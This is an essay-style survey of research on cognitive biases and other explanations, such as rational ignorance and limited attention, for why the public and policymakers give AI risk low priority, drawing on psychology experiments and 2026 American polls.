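# Cognitive biases in how the public and policymakers respond to AI risk

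## What counts as a bias in judging AI risk

Cognitive biases are systematic errors of judgement. Cognitive scientists and AI researchers have used them to explain how the public and policymakers respond to AI risk, and usually to explain why they underreact. In polls, most people say they worry about advanced AI and want governments to regulate it, yet very few name it as a leading national problem. On this account, the gap is due to faulty intuition. The same psychology can also lead people to overreact, for instance if their idea of AI comes from films about killer robots.

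People who want a stronger response to AI risk call for laws regulating AI companies, agreements between countries, and more alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Engagement here means giving AI risk attention, priority or action, as distinct from holding an opinion about it when a pollster asks. Present harms from AI include misinformation, scams that use faked voices, and algorithms that treat some groups unfairly. More distant risks include mass unemployment, loss of control over systems more capable than people, and existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A person can sensibly care about the present harms and ignore the distant risks, or the reverse, so saying that people underrate AI risk means little without specifying which risk.

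### Three standards of error

A heuristic is a mental shortcut that usually works but sometimes leads people wrong in a predictable direction. For example, people may judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. The predictable error is called a bias. Psychologists often assign such shortcuts to System 1, their name for fast, intuitive thinking, and call slow, deliberate thinking System 2. *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* (Davies and Roy-Stang, 2025), a review, adopts a definition in which biased thinking produces representations "systematically distorted compared to some aspect of objective reality". This definition is difficult to apply because it requires a standard to compare judgements with. Psychologists have used three: a known frequency, a rule of logic, and consistency between two versions of the same question.

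Death records provide known frequencies against which people's estimates can be checked. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, describes a 1978 study in which Lichtenstein and colleagues asked people how often various things kill. Participants judged that accidents cause as many deaths as disease, when disease causes about sixteen times as many. They also wrongly judged that homicide kills more people than diabetes.

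There is no record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate how often they happen. An insurer predicts car accidents from the history of similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a civilisation-ending asteroid impact by extrapolating from thousands of small ones. Human extinction caused by AI resembles no past event, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas-Groff (2023) found that different ways of choosing and combining reference classes give a starting probability of AI-caused extinction by 2070 anywhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. Someone who estimates 1% could therefore look alarmist or complacent, depending on the comparison. Freitas-Groff still thinks the exercise gives a non-speculative case for concern, while Narayanan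 and Kapoor think such numbers are too weak to guide public policy.

Forecasters' track records are a poor test of whether they overstate very small probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they forecast, with those probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. One reports them faithfully. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, and so overstates a one-in-a-million event ten-thousandfold. The Brier score penalises a forecast by the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). Never going below 1% adds an average of 0.01³/3, or about 0.0000003 points, to the second forecaster's penalty per forecast. This difference is so small compared with the effect of luck that Narayanan and Kapoor calculate it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts to have a 95% chance of seeing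 the better forecaster ahead.

The standard example of a judgment that breaks a rule of logic is the Linda problem, devised by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Participants read about Linda, a bright, outspoken philosophy graduate who had been concerned about discrimination. Of 88 undergraduates, 89% ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "bank teller". Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the ranking breaks the rule that P(A and B) can never exceed P(A). Professional analysts made a similar error at a forecasting congress, where one group gave a higher probability to a Russian invasion of Poland together with a break in US–Soviet relations than a separate group gave to the break alone.

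Davies and Roy-Stang suggest an AI version of the Linda problem. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that exceeds the average human in nearly all domains. Someone who thinks it more likely that company Z will build AGI this century than that anyone will is making the same mistake people make about Linda. A test like this could detect inconsistent answers, but it could not show whether a person's estimate of the chance of catastrophe is biased, which is what people actually argue about, because 10% and 0.01% are both logically consistent estimates.

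This kind of error can make AI risk seem higher or lower than it is. A detailed story of how an AI takes over can seem likelier than it is, and so can a detailed reassurance that depends on five safeguards all holding. Yudkowsky adds that people underestimate the chance that at least one of many unlikely things will happen, and extinction, which could come about in many ways, is such an event. Seven independent tries with a 10% chance of success each give a 52% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9⁷), while seven with a 90% chance each give a 48% chance of succeeding every time (0.9⁷). Participants in one experiment consistently bet on succeeding every time, although it was less likely.

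The remaining test is whether people answer two versions of the same question consistently. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, 72% of participants chose a treatment that would save 200 of 600 patients, but only 22% chose the same treatment when it was described as letting 400 die. The Forecasting Research Institute found something comparable when it surveyed the public about human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% when respondents gave a percentage, and 1 in 15 million when they gave odds of 1 in X and were shown examples such as the chance of a lightning strike.

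The two median answers differ by a factor of 750,000. In the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, an employee wrote that the size of the effect had surprised the staff, and guessed that it would be smaller among experts, who mostly had views on the subject already. Another reader replied that even a much smaller effect could greatly change the experts' headline figures. The survey covered extinction in general, not AI alone, and because the odds version came with examples, it is unclear how much of the gap was due to the format itself. At least one of the medians must be badly wrong, but the comparison cannot show which. Similarly, any experiment on AI catastrophe that rests on consistency can show that people's answers change with something irrelevant, but not whether people worry too little or too much.

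### From a 2008 chapter to a 2025 review

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at the Singularity Institute, an early AI safety organisation, wrote the 2008 chapter for a volume on global catastrophic risks. People sometimes asked him why, if an extinction risk was real, more people weren't doing something about it. His chapter collects possible answers from psychology: people cannot remember an extinction, they let a technology's benefits affect how they judge its dangers, and they have seen many films in which the world gets saved.

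One answer comes from Latané and Darley's experiments on bystanders. When smoke came under the door of a room, 75% of people sitting alone left to report it, but only 10% did when two others present deliberately ignored it. Yudkowsky thought that people look around for signs of alarm, see everyone else looking calm, and conclude that there is no emergency. He recognized that a smoky room is very different from a threat to humanity's survival, and wrote that there was not yet any experimental literature specific to existential risks, and that there should be.

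In 2018 the AI researcher Andrew Critch drafted a shorter list for people who build AI systems. Psychologists had by then failed to reproduce many well-known experiments, so Critch chose effects that had held up. These included the illusion of control, which is overestimating one's influence over an outcome, and the mere-exposure effect, which is growing to like things one sees often. A team that works with a system every day might come to feel it is safe just because it is familiar. Critch meant to include the list in a research agenda on AI and human survival, but a prospective coauthor wanted it removed, fearing that AI researchers would know too little cognitive science. The list appeared only after May 2023. Critch acknowledged that some of these biases could raise estimates of risk as well as lower them, but he did not think inflated estimates were slowing AI development.

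The review by Davies and Roy-Stang is the most extensive of these lists, with twenty main headings. They started with existing catalogues, including Yudkowsky's chapter and lists drawn up for project managers, and chose biases that seemed relevant to alignment. They then dropped those with less convincing evidence and those for which they could find no meaningful AI example. This is a reasonable way to compile a survey, but it guarantees that every bias left on the list will look relevant to AI, so the length of the list is not evidence that biases explain much about how people respond to AI risk.

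The review mostly offers hypotheses. The experiments behind each bias come from other subjects, and Davies and Roy-Stang write only that the biases "could" or "might" affect judgements about AI, often in both directions. Repeated headlines about doom might make AI seem more dangerous than it is, and repeated company assurances might make it seem safer. A few safety failures might persuade people that AI is uncontrollable and lead to needless precautions. Davies and Roy-Stang also sketch studies to test these hypotheses. For the illusion of control, participants would play a game with AI partners that follow instructions 100%, 90% or 80% of the time, then rate how much control they had. For the bystander effect, researchers would survey people who see a high risk of catastrophe about whether they think others are acting and whether they act themselves.

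### The argument in four premises

Yudkowsky's question carries an argument inside it, which is easier to test in pieces:

1. AI risk deserves more engagement than it gets.
2. People engage with it little.
3. Cognitive biases are a main cause of the low engagement.
4. Correcting those biases would raise engagement.

The premise that AI risk deserves more engagement depends partly on facts about AI and partly on values. Good evidence that catastrophe is very unlikely would count against it, and so would evidence that the proposed laws, research and treaties would not reduce the danger or would do more harm than good. Informed people disagree about how large the danger is. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster, a generalist with a strong record on short-range questions, put it at 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg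 and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion, with incentives to share the best arguments, did not materially move either side. Someone could accept the lower figure and still hold that a 0.38% chance of extinction deserves far more attention than it receives.

The claim of low engagement is the easiest of the four to check. It would count against the claim if people often mentioned AI in polls without being prompted, or if large numbers of them voted, donated or wrote to their representatives because of it. A high level of stated worry would not count against it, because telling a pollster you are worried is expressing an opinion rather than engaging with the issue.

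To blame biases for low engagement with AI risk, a researcher would have to show that a bias affects judgements about AI itself, that it reduces engagement, and that its effect is large compared with those of more ordinary explanations. People may know little about the subject, trust experts who think the risk is small, have more pressing problems, or see nothing useful they could do. None of these is an error by any of the standards above. If people who resist a given bias in tests engaged no more than people who show it, that would cast doubt on the claim that the bias explains low engagement.

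Attempts to correct a bias may fail. Yudkowsky describes a mock negligence case about a flood. When participants did not know whether a flood had happened, 76% thought it so unlikely that the city needed no precautions. Among those who knew it had happened, 57% found the city negligent, and 56% still did when explicitly told to avoid hindsight. Training can do better. In one experiment, people gave ranges that they were 98% sure contained the right answer, so only 2% of answers should have fallen outside. Training cut the actual share from 34% to 19%. Even a correction that worked perfectly could lower engagement, because someone who fears AI because of a film would presumably fear it less once corrected. The premise that removing a bias increases engagement needs experimental support, and any experiment in which engagement stayed flat or fell would count against it.

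### Biased origins and the bias blind spot

Even if psychologists showed that most people dismiss AI risk out of wishful thinking, the risk could still be negligible. Treating a belief as false because of its origin is the genetic fallacy, and Yudkowsky closes his chapter with a warning against it. He tells readers to address an opponent's factual errors first, because if there are none, the psychology hardly matters. Calling a novel about an asteroid strike neurotic does not change the odds of a strike, which have to be estimated through astronomy.

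If a belief comes from a bias, there is less reason to trust it. This matters most when people cite the belief itself as evidence, as they do with surveys of experts. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that selection inflates the risk estimates in these surveys, because the belief that AI can change the world helps draw people into AI research, and because a high estimate of doom has become a sign of commitment in the AI safety community. If they are right, the survey medians deserve less weight, but the danger itself is unchanged. People who worry about AI risk also suspect bias in those who don't. Yudkowsky suggests that extinction is so unpleasant to think about that people look much harder for reasons it won't happen than for reasons it will.

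Both sides may be identifying real biases, but they are likely to notice them more readily in each other than in themselves, a tendency called the bias blind spot. Pronin, Lin and Ross, in *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), gave 24 Stanford students descriptions of eight biases and asked how strongly they and the average American showed each, on a scale from 1 to 9. The students gave themselves 5.31 and the average American 6.75. The students might really have been less biased than the average American, so the researchers asked another class to compare themselves with their own classmates. The gap shrank but remained (5.05 against 5.85). A class cannot on average be less biased than its average member, so this gap shows an error even without a separate measure of the students' biases. The gap did not appear for procrastination or fear of public speaking, which people can observe in themselves.

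Explaining the bias to people had little effect. In a further study, 79 of 91 students rated themselves better than their average peer across six traits. They then read that most people overrate themselves in this way, but only 24% of the 79 accepted that they had done so, and 13% thought they had been too modest. The samples were small and came from one university, except for 76 travellers at San Francisco airport, who showed the same pattern. However, later studies cited in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (2022) often find the bias, including in children.

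Pronin (2007), in *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment*, traces the blind spot to two habits besides the wish to think well of oneself. People look inward for signs of bias, although bias mostly works outside awareness. They also assume that they see the facts as they are, and so conclude that anyone who disagrees must be biased. The 2002 studies did not concern AI, but the forecasting tournament produced a long disagreement between people who each believe they have looked honestly at the evidence. One reader of the institute's announcement proposed giving the participants personality tests, and guessed that the worried would score higher on neuroticism than the sceptical, because temperament may determine how dangerous the world looks in general. If so, temperament would explain the sceptics' calm as well as the others' alarm.

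## Concern about AI and the priority people give it

American polls from 2026 offer a first check on whether people engage little with AI risk. Their questions measure three things. Concern is how worried people say they are when asked about AI. Support is whether they favour a particular policy, such as safety standards for AI companies. Unprompted priority, or salience, is whether AI comes to mind when they are asked about the country's problems in general. Pollsters rarely measure action, which is what people do about AI risk.

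### The American polls side by side

*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) includes a direct question about human survival, put to 1,202 adults in late September. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports a Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters from May. *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (Associated Press, 2026) covers a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026) covers a later AP-NORC poll on what mattered to people's vote in the November midterm elections.

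Two other pollsters let respondents name the issue themselves. Gallup asks a sample of adults every month, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?", and sorts the answers under headings such as immigration or the advancement of computers and technology. In July, Pew Research Center asked 2,779 registered voters which one issue they most wanted candidates for Congress to talk about (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026, *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*).

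| What the question measures | Question | Answer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern | Could future AI systems threaten human survival? | 73% very or somewhat concerned | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| Concern | How fast is AI developing? | 64% too fast | Associated Press |
| Support | Should AI companies have to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development? | 86% yes | Quinnipiac University Poll |
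| Support | How urgent is it for the federal government to address AI regulation? | 77% extremely or very urgent | Balara |
| Priority, with AI named | Which issues are among the most important to your vote? | 35% include AI | EconoTimes |
| Unprompted priority | Which one issue should candidates talk about? | AI below 4% | Daniller and colleagues |
| Unprompted priority | What is the country's most important problem? | 1% computers or technology (September) | Gallup |

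The 73% who worry about human survival consist of 38% who are very concerned and 35% who are somewhat concerned. Quinnipiac asked respondents whether they were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so, and 52% chose the humans and 33% the agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and that they want to slow AI development but not stop it. Americans are more uneasy about AI than people in most other countries. In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, a median of 34% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 50% in the United States and 16% in South Korea.

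Gallup's 1% represents very few people. In July, fewer than 0.5% of the 1,200 adults Gallup (2026) interviewed mentioned technology, which is five people at most. In August and September the share rounded to 1%, or about a dozen people in a sample of that size, so the apparent rise may be due to chance. The technology category also includes complaints unrelated to AI, while Gallup may count someone who fears losing a job to AI under unemployment.

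AI is little more prominent in surveys closer to the election. *Nine things on US voters' minds ahead of midterm elections* (Lange, 2026) reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 48% of registered voters called the cost of living the top issue for their vote, 26% democratic norms and 13% immigration, leaving at most 13% for all other issues. In the Associated Press' survey of voters, covered in PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters' top issues* (2026), about four in ten named the economy and three in ten the state of democracy. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, health care and the Iran war came out ahead in Gallup's list of midterm issues. Senior congressional staffers had expected similar priorities in the spring. Asked for the three issues they thought would matter most to voters, 93% picked inflation and 6% picked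 AI or data centers, according to Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026).

There is less evidence on action, and most of it concerns the data centers that AI companies build. In exit polls from the Ohio Senate race, CBS News (2026) found that voters who opposed data centers in their community backed the Democrat Sherrod Brown, who won. Many of them would presumably have voted for Brown anyway, and people can oppose a nearby data center without worrying about extinction. To measure engagement with AI risk properly, pollsters would have to ask people what they had done about it in the past year and check the answers against evidence such as donation records or letters to Congress.

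### How the wording of questions widens the gap

In September 2025 the campaign group Demand Progress asked 2,000 adults whether AI could "be used in ways that are dangerous" in the next few years, giving the development of biological or nuclear weapons and the blackmail of users as examples. Its *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) reports that 63% said yes, 17% said no and the rest were unsure. Almost any technology could be used dangerously, and the question gave only examples of harm. People also tend to agree with a statement whatever its content, which survey researchers call acquiescence. Schuman and Presser's *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981) describes an experiment in which about 60% of one group agreed that individuals are more to blame for crime than social conditions, while about 57% of another group agreed with the reverse.

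Acquiescence can't account for most of the support for AI regulation, because large majorities remain when people have to choose between options. Fox News had voters choose between protecting the public interest and promoting innovation, and 80% chose protection. When Quinnipiac offered four positions on the pace of development, about 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. The AI Policy Institute, a research group that polls on advanced AI, surveyed 1,007 likely voters to check whether support survives changes in wording. The institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 86% favoured a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, and that the pattern of support was the same across framings.

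These are still rather easy choices. Quinnipiac's question on safety standards mentions a downside, slower AI development, but this is hardly a downside to the 64% of Americans who already think AI is moving too fast. When both options sound respectable, opinion can split almost evenly. Voters in a Fox News poll split 51% to 49% on whether the United States should coordinate AI regulation with other countries or act alone. A question that named a downside people would feel themselves, such as a tax or a delay in new medicines, would better test how much they want regulation.

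Some people may also have had no opinion until the interviewer asked for one. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), Philip Converse used surveys that asked the same Americans the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On some issues their answers changed so much, and with so little pattern, that Converse concluded many of them had no real opinion and were answering more or less at random. John Zaller drew a milder conclusion in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), arguing that most people hold several half-formed and conflicting thoughts about an issue and answer from whichever are uppermost in their minds at that moment. Recent news and the question itself both affect which thoughts those are.

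Several pollsters have asked about the pace of AI in different words, which allows a rough check on how much the wording matters. In the AP-NORC poll, 64% said AI was advancing too fast and 27% said the pace was about right. The Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports 63% and 19%, with another 16% not sure. Excluding those who were not sure raises Pew's 63% to 75%, which is 11 points above AP-NORC. A poll from early May cited by YouGov (2026) found 71%. Wording and timing therefore seem to move the figure by around ten points, which is not enough to overturn the majority. Individuals may still change their answers, since random changes in opposite directions cancel out in the total. Only a survey that returned to the same people, as Converse's did, could show whether their opinions are steady.

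Open questions distort in the other direction. Schuman and Scott, in *Problems in the Use of Survey Questions to Measure Public Opinion* (1987), asked one group of Americans an open question about the country's most important problem. Only 2.4% named any of these four: the energy shortage, the quality of public schools, legalized abortion or pollution. Another group heard those four read out and was free to name something else, and 60% chose one of the four. People knew about problems such as the quality of schools but needed a reminder to consider them as answers.

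Gallup's interviewers read out no list. They do accept more than one answer, since the September percentages add up to 133%, so having to pick a single problem is not what keeps AI near the bottom. Other things come to mind first. In September 30% named the government or poor leadership, 13% the cost of living, and 10% immigration. Other issues also shrink when pollsters stop naming them:

| Issue | Among the most important to their vote (EconoTimes, AP-NORC, October) | Named without prompting (Gallup, September) |
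|---|---|---|
| Economy | 85% | 31% (all economic problems) |
| Cost of living | 84% | 13% |
| Health care | 69% | 3% |
| Iran war | 64% | 7% (war in the Middle East) |
| AI | 35% | 1% (computers and technology) |

The comparison is rough because the two polls differ in timing and categories. But health care drops from 69% in one to 3% in the other, and few people would conclude from this that Americans are irrational about health care. For the same reason, the 1% for technology is weak evidence of a bias about AI. The 73% and the 1% are both misleading when quoted alone, since the first exaggerates how much the public cares about AI and the second understates it.

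The 35% is harder to attribute to wording, because these respondents were asked about AI by name and could choose as many issues as they liked. They chose AI about half as often as health care and well under half as often as the economy. A theory of bias, or some more ordinary theory, has to explain this lower rank.

### Rational ignorance

Money worries explain part of why people rank AI below other issues. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 49% of Americans said their household finances had got worse since January 2025, and fuel prices had surged since the war with Iran began in February. People who struggle to pay for fuel are not making an error when they care more about that than about AI.

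Anthony Downs offered a more general explanation in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957). Becoming informed about politics takes time, and one vote almost never changes the result. Let *p* be the chance that a single vote decides the outcome, *B* the benefit to the voter if the better side wins, and *c* the value of the time needed to find out which side is better. Finding out is worthwhile only if *pB* is greater than *c*. Gelman, Silver and Edlin, in *What Is the Probability Your Vote Will Make a Difference?* (2012), put *p* at about 1 in 60 million for the average American voter in the 2008 presidential election. If the better president were worth $60,000 to a voter, *pB* would be a tenth of a cent. Economists call it rational ignorance when people stay uninformed because learning more is not worth their time.

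This calculation assumes selfish voters. Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan replied in *Voting as a Rational Choice* (2007) that many people vote for what they think is good for the country, and for such a voter *B* grows with the number of people affected. If one candidate's policies would lower the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills everyone in the United States by 1 in 100,000, they would save an average of 3,400 lives in a population of 340 million. At $10 million per life, *B* is $34 billion and *pB* is about $570, enough to justify a few evenings of reading. An altruistic voter could therefore find AI worth studying even if catastrophe is very unlikely.

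However, *B* is the difference between the candidates, not the size of the danger. In Pew's July survey, 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy, the highest share among twelve policy areas, compared with 33% on the budget deficit. If the parties would do the same things about AI, *B* is close to zero for an altruist too. If the parties differ and voters haven't noticed, some reading would reveal the difference, but voters can't know that before they read.

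Downs's argument explains why people know little about AI better than it explains why they rank it low, since a voter who cares about inflation has the same tiny chance of casting the deciding vote. The two issues differ in *c*. People learn the price of fuel whenever they fill the tank, whereas finding out whether an AI system could escape human control takes real effort, and an amateur may not be able to judge the answer. Rational ignorance also fits the combination of high concern and low priority fairly well, because telling an interviewer that you are worried takes no effort.

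### Distrust, expert disagreement and support for regulation

People might also give AI a low priority because they doubt that anyone will deal with it properly. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. According to the University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI's Societal Impact*, 67% of Americans have little or no confidence that the US government can regulate AI, and 59% have little or no confidence that US companies will develop it responsibly. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he was worried about AI but added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". If most people can't do anything to control AI either, worrying about it without acting is not an error.

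In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) used a nationally representative American survey from 2023, the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, to study who supports AI regulation. They separated softer measures, such as slowing AI development, from stronger ones, such as banning some advanced systems. People who saw more risk in AI were more likely to support both kinds. So were people who trusted the government, presumably because people who distrust it expect it to regulate badly. People who trusted AI companies or AI systems themselves were less likely to support restrictions, so distrust of companies and distrust of government are associated with opposite attitudes to regulation.

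Bullock and colleagues review earlier research, including a Singapore study in which acceptance of autonomous AI systems depended on perceived risk and on trust in the government to regulate. They also cite an experiment by Heinrich and Witko (2024) in which telling people that AI might replace workers raised support for regulation among those who knew more about technology. Bad news about AI may therefore matter most to people who already know enough to make sense of it. If so, campaigns aimed at the least informed would achieve less than their designers hope.

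These links do not show that trust or perceived risk causes anyone to support regulation. In the AIMS survey, people reported their trust, fears and policy views together, and a person who wants AI banned for some other reason may come to see it as risky. The data are also from 2023, and with 86% of Americans behind safety standards in 2026, much less variation in support is left to explain. The priority people give AI now needs explaining, and Bullock and colleagues did not set out to model it.

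To test whether distrust lowers priority, a researcher could compare people who are equally worried about AI but differ in how much they trust the government. If distrust does lower priority, those with more trust should rank AI higher. The effect may be only modest, since people who think little of the government still rank the economy first, even though the government also sets economic policy. Some distrust may also appear elsewhere on the list. Bad government was the most common answer to Gallup's open question in September, and someone who thinks AI is dangerous because politicians won't regulate it could well give that answer.

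Expert disagreement is another reason a sensible person might not give AI risk priority. In the 2022 tournament, AI experts put the risk at 3% and superforecasters put it at 0.38%. An outsider who cannot tell which group was right might wait for them to agree, but this uncertainty does not justify acting as if the risk were zero. Someone who gave both groups equal weight would estimate the risk at about 1.7%, which most people would think far too high for a plane journey. Disagreement ought to lower people's concern as well as the priority they give AI, yet concern is high. It may matter more for legislators, who have to defend their decisions by citing an authority.

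### Limited attention and the finite pool of worry

According to the finite pool of worry hypothesis, which Elke Weber applied to climate change in 2006, people can only worry so much, so concern about one danger falls when concern about another rises, even if the first danger is as large as before. If this held for AI, war and inflation would make people less worried about it. The 2026 polls do not seem to fit this, since 73% of Americans were concerned about AI and human survival even with a war and rising prices on their minds.

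The polls fit a limit on people's attention better than a limit on their worry. Sisco, Weber and colleagues examined both in *Examining Evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry and Finite Pool of Attention Hypotheses* (2023), with COVID-19 as the competing danger. Attention to climate change fell when attention to the pandemic rose, but worry about the pandemic did not reduce worry about the climate.

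In February 2020, Gallup found that 9% of Americans rated the economy as poor and 11% named an economic problem as the country's most important. By July, the pandemic had shut down much of the country and 33% rated the economy as poor, but only 9% named an economic problem. The virus and the protests over police violence were competing for their attention. People can think a problem has grown worse without giving it higher priority, so the low priority they give AI when unprompted does not necessarily mean that they dismiss it.

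Limited attention may not be a bias, since nobody can attend to everything and everyone has to leave most problems to other people. It would be a bias if people gave AI a lower priority than their own beliefs implied. For example, someone might think AI more likely to kill their children than anything else on the list, but care more about fuel prices only because they are in the news every day. To find such cases, pollsters would have to ask the same people for both their risk estimates and their priorities. News can also make people rank AI too high. A dramatic AI accident could put the subject at the top of Gallup's list for a month, displacing problems that do more harm.

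Critics of talk about extinction also appeal to limited attention, arguing that such talk distracts people from the harm AI already does, such as discrimination and misinformation. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks this argument into steps and questions each of them. One step is that talk of extinction creates hype and draws investment into AI. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused the investment, which then caused the talk of extinction. Even if the talk did attract investment, critics would still have to show that the investment led people to neglect present harms.

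In *Existential Risk Narratives About Artificial Intelligence Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025), the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether headlines about extinction distract individuals from AI's present harms. They ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 participants in the United States and the United Kingdom, according to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, others read about its present harms, and others read about its benefits. If worry were a fixed quantity, those who read about catastrophe should have become less concerned about discrimination and job losses.

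People who read headlines about AI catastrophe became more afraid of catastrophe, but their concern about present harms stayed high and remained well above their concern about catastrophe. This is the best available evidence on whether warnings about extinction make the public forget everyday harms, and it counts against that claim. It counts equally against the reverse claim, that concern about present harms leaves people unable to worry about extinction.

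The experiments have two limits as evidence about priority. Participants rated their concern after reading a few headlines, whereas the distraction argument is about years of news coverage. The rating scales also let participants report high concern about every risk at once. If attention is limited, the effects would appear when people have to choose between risks, for example when dividing a fixed budget between research on AI bias and research on loss of control. Hoes and Gilardi's ratings cannot rule out that extinction headlines would change such a choice.

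Institutions constantly have to choose among priorities, because a parliamentary committee can hold only so many hearings and a research funder has only so much money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts the Zurich result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as open questions. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can overlook documented harms. A legislature could neglect present harms in this way even if all its voters and members worried about them as much as before.

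## Fast and slow thinking, and whether deliberation changes views of AI

People who worry about AI may still rank it low because of competing problems and lack of time. They may also be judging AI by intuition, without examining that judgment. According to dual-process theory, many errors happen because people accept a fast System 1 answer without checking it with slower System 2 thinking. If that is why they neglect AI risk, they should take it more seriously after thinking it over. Researchers have come close to testing this. Some measured how reflective people are and what they think of AI, and others gave members of the public, or forecasters who disagreed, hours or weeks to discuss it.

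### How an intuitive answer survives

In the usual version of the theory, a question first brings an answer to mind without effort. The person may give that answer straight away or check it first. Someone who checks may replace the answer, keep it, or spend the effort finding reasons for it. A person asked whether AI could escape human control might think of a helpful chatbot and say no, or think of a film and say yes, without checking either answer.

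The best-known illustration of fast and slow thinking is an arithmetic problem in which a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The ball costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05. People who get it wrong could nearly always have found the mistake by adding up the two prices.

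Frederick (2005), in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, combined this problem with two similar ones to make the Cognitive Reflection Test. One of the others asks how long 100 machines need to make 100 widgets if 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes. The tempting answer is 100 minutes, but the right one is 5. About 3,400 people, most of them university students, took the test. They averaged 1.24 correct answers out of 3, and a third got none right. Those who wrongly answered 10 cents to the bat-and-ball problem guessed that 92% of other people would solve it, whereas those who correctly answered 5 cents guessed 62%. The first group thought the problem was easier, presumably because they hadn't noticed that there was anything to check.

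Frederick describes the test as measuring the ability or disposition to "resist reporting the first response that comes to mind". But the problems also require arithmetic, and scores correlated at 0.44 with results on the SAT, the American college entrance exam, so a high scorer may be good with numbers rather than unusually careful. Many studies of attitudes instead use a questionnaire that measures need for cognition, or how much people enjoy thinking hard. In Frederick's data, scores on the two correlated at only 0.22, so they share less than 5% of their variance (0.22² ≈ 0.048). A finding about people who enjoy thinking may therefore not hold for people who check their answers.

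### Are there really two kinds of thinking?

Early dual-process theorists described one kind of thinking as fast, unconscious, automatic and prone to error, and the other as slow, conscious, controlled and usually right. Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, kept very few of these features in their definition. Type 1 processes are autonomous, meaning they run by themselves once triggered, and they do not depend on working memory, the limited store people use to hold and manipulate information. Type 2 processes depend on working memory and let people reason about hypothetical situations without confusing them with the real one. Differences in speed, consciousness and accuracy often accompany the two types but do not define them.

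Fast judgements about AI can be correct. An engineer who has tested hundreds of AI systems might be right to feel uneasy about one before being able to say why. Slow thinking can also go wrong, for example when someone reasons carefully from a false idea of how AI systems work. To show that an intuition about AI is biased, a researcher still needs to test it against one of the standards of error that apply to any other judgement.

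In *The Mythical Number Two* (2018), David Melnikoff and John Bargh argued that psychologists should stop dividing thinking into two types. The division only makes sense, they wrote, if the features of each type go together, so that an unintentional process is usually also unconscious, uncontrollable and efficient, and nobody had shown that they do. The essay *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning* describes how they apply this to the bat-and-ball problem. People can't help thinking of 10 cents, and no experimenter has found a way to make them think of 8 or 13 cents first. But the answer is intentional, since it occurs only to people who are trying to solve the problem. So even the theory's standard example has one feature from each type.

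In *The Mythical Dual-Process Typology* (2018), Pennycook, De Neys and colleagues, including Evans and Stanovich, replied that Melnikoff and Bargh had attacked a version of the theory that its current supporters already rejected. That is true of Evans and Stanovich, who had dropped the columns five years earlier, but popular accounts of why people neglect AI often still rely on the older version, in which intuition is the part of the mind that gets things wrong. *Only One?* (2013), a commentary on Evans and Stanovich's 2013 paper, argued that their slimmer model looked much like a single-process theory, in which people reason in the same way throughout and differ only in how much effort they put in.

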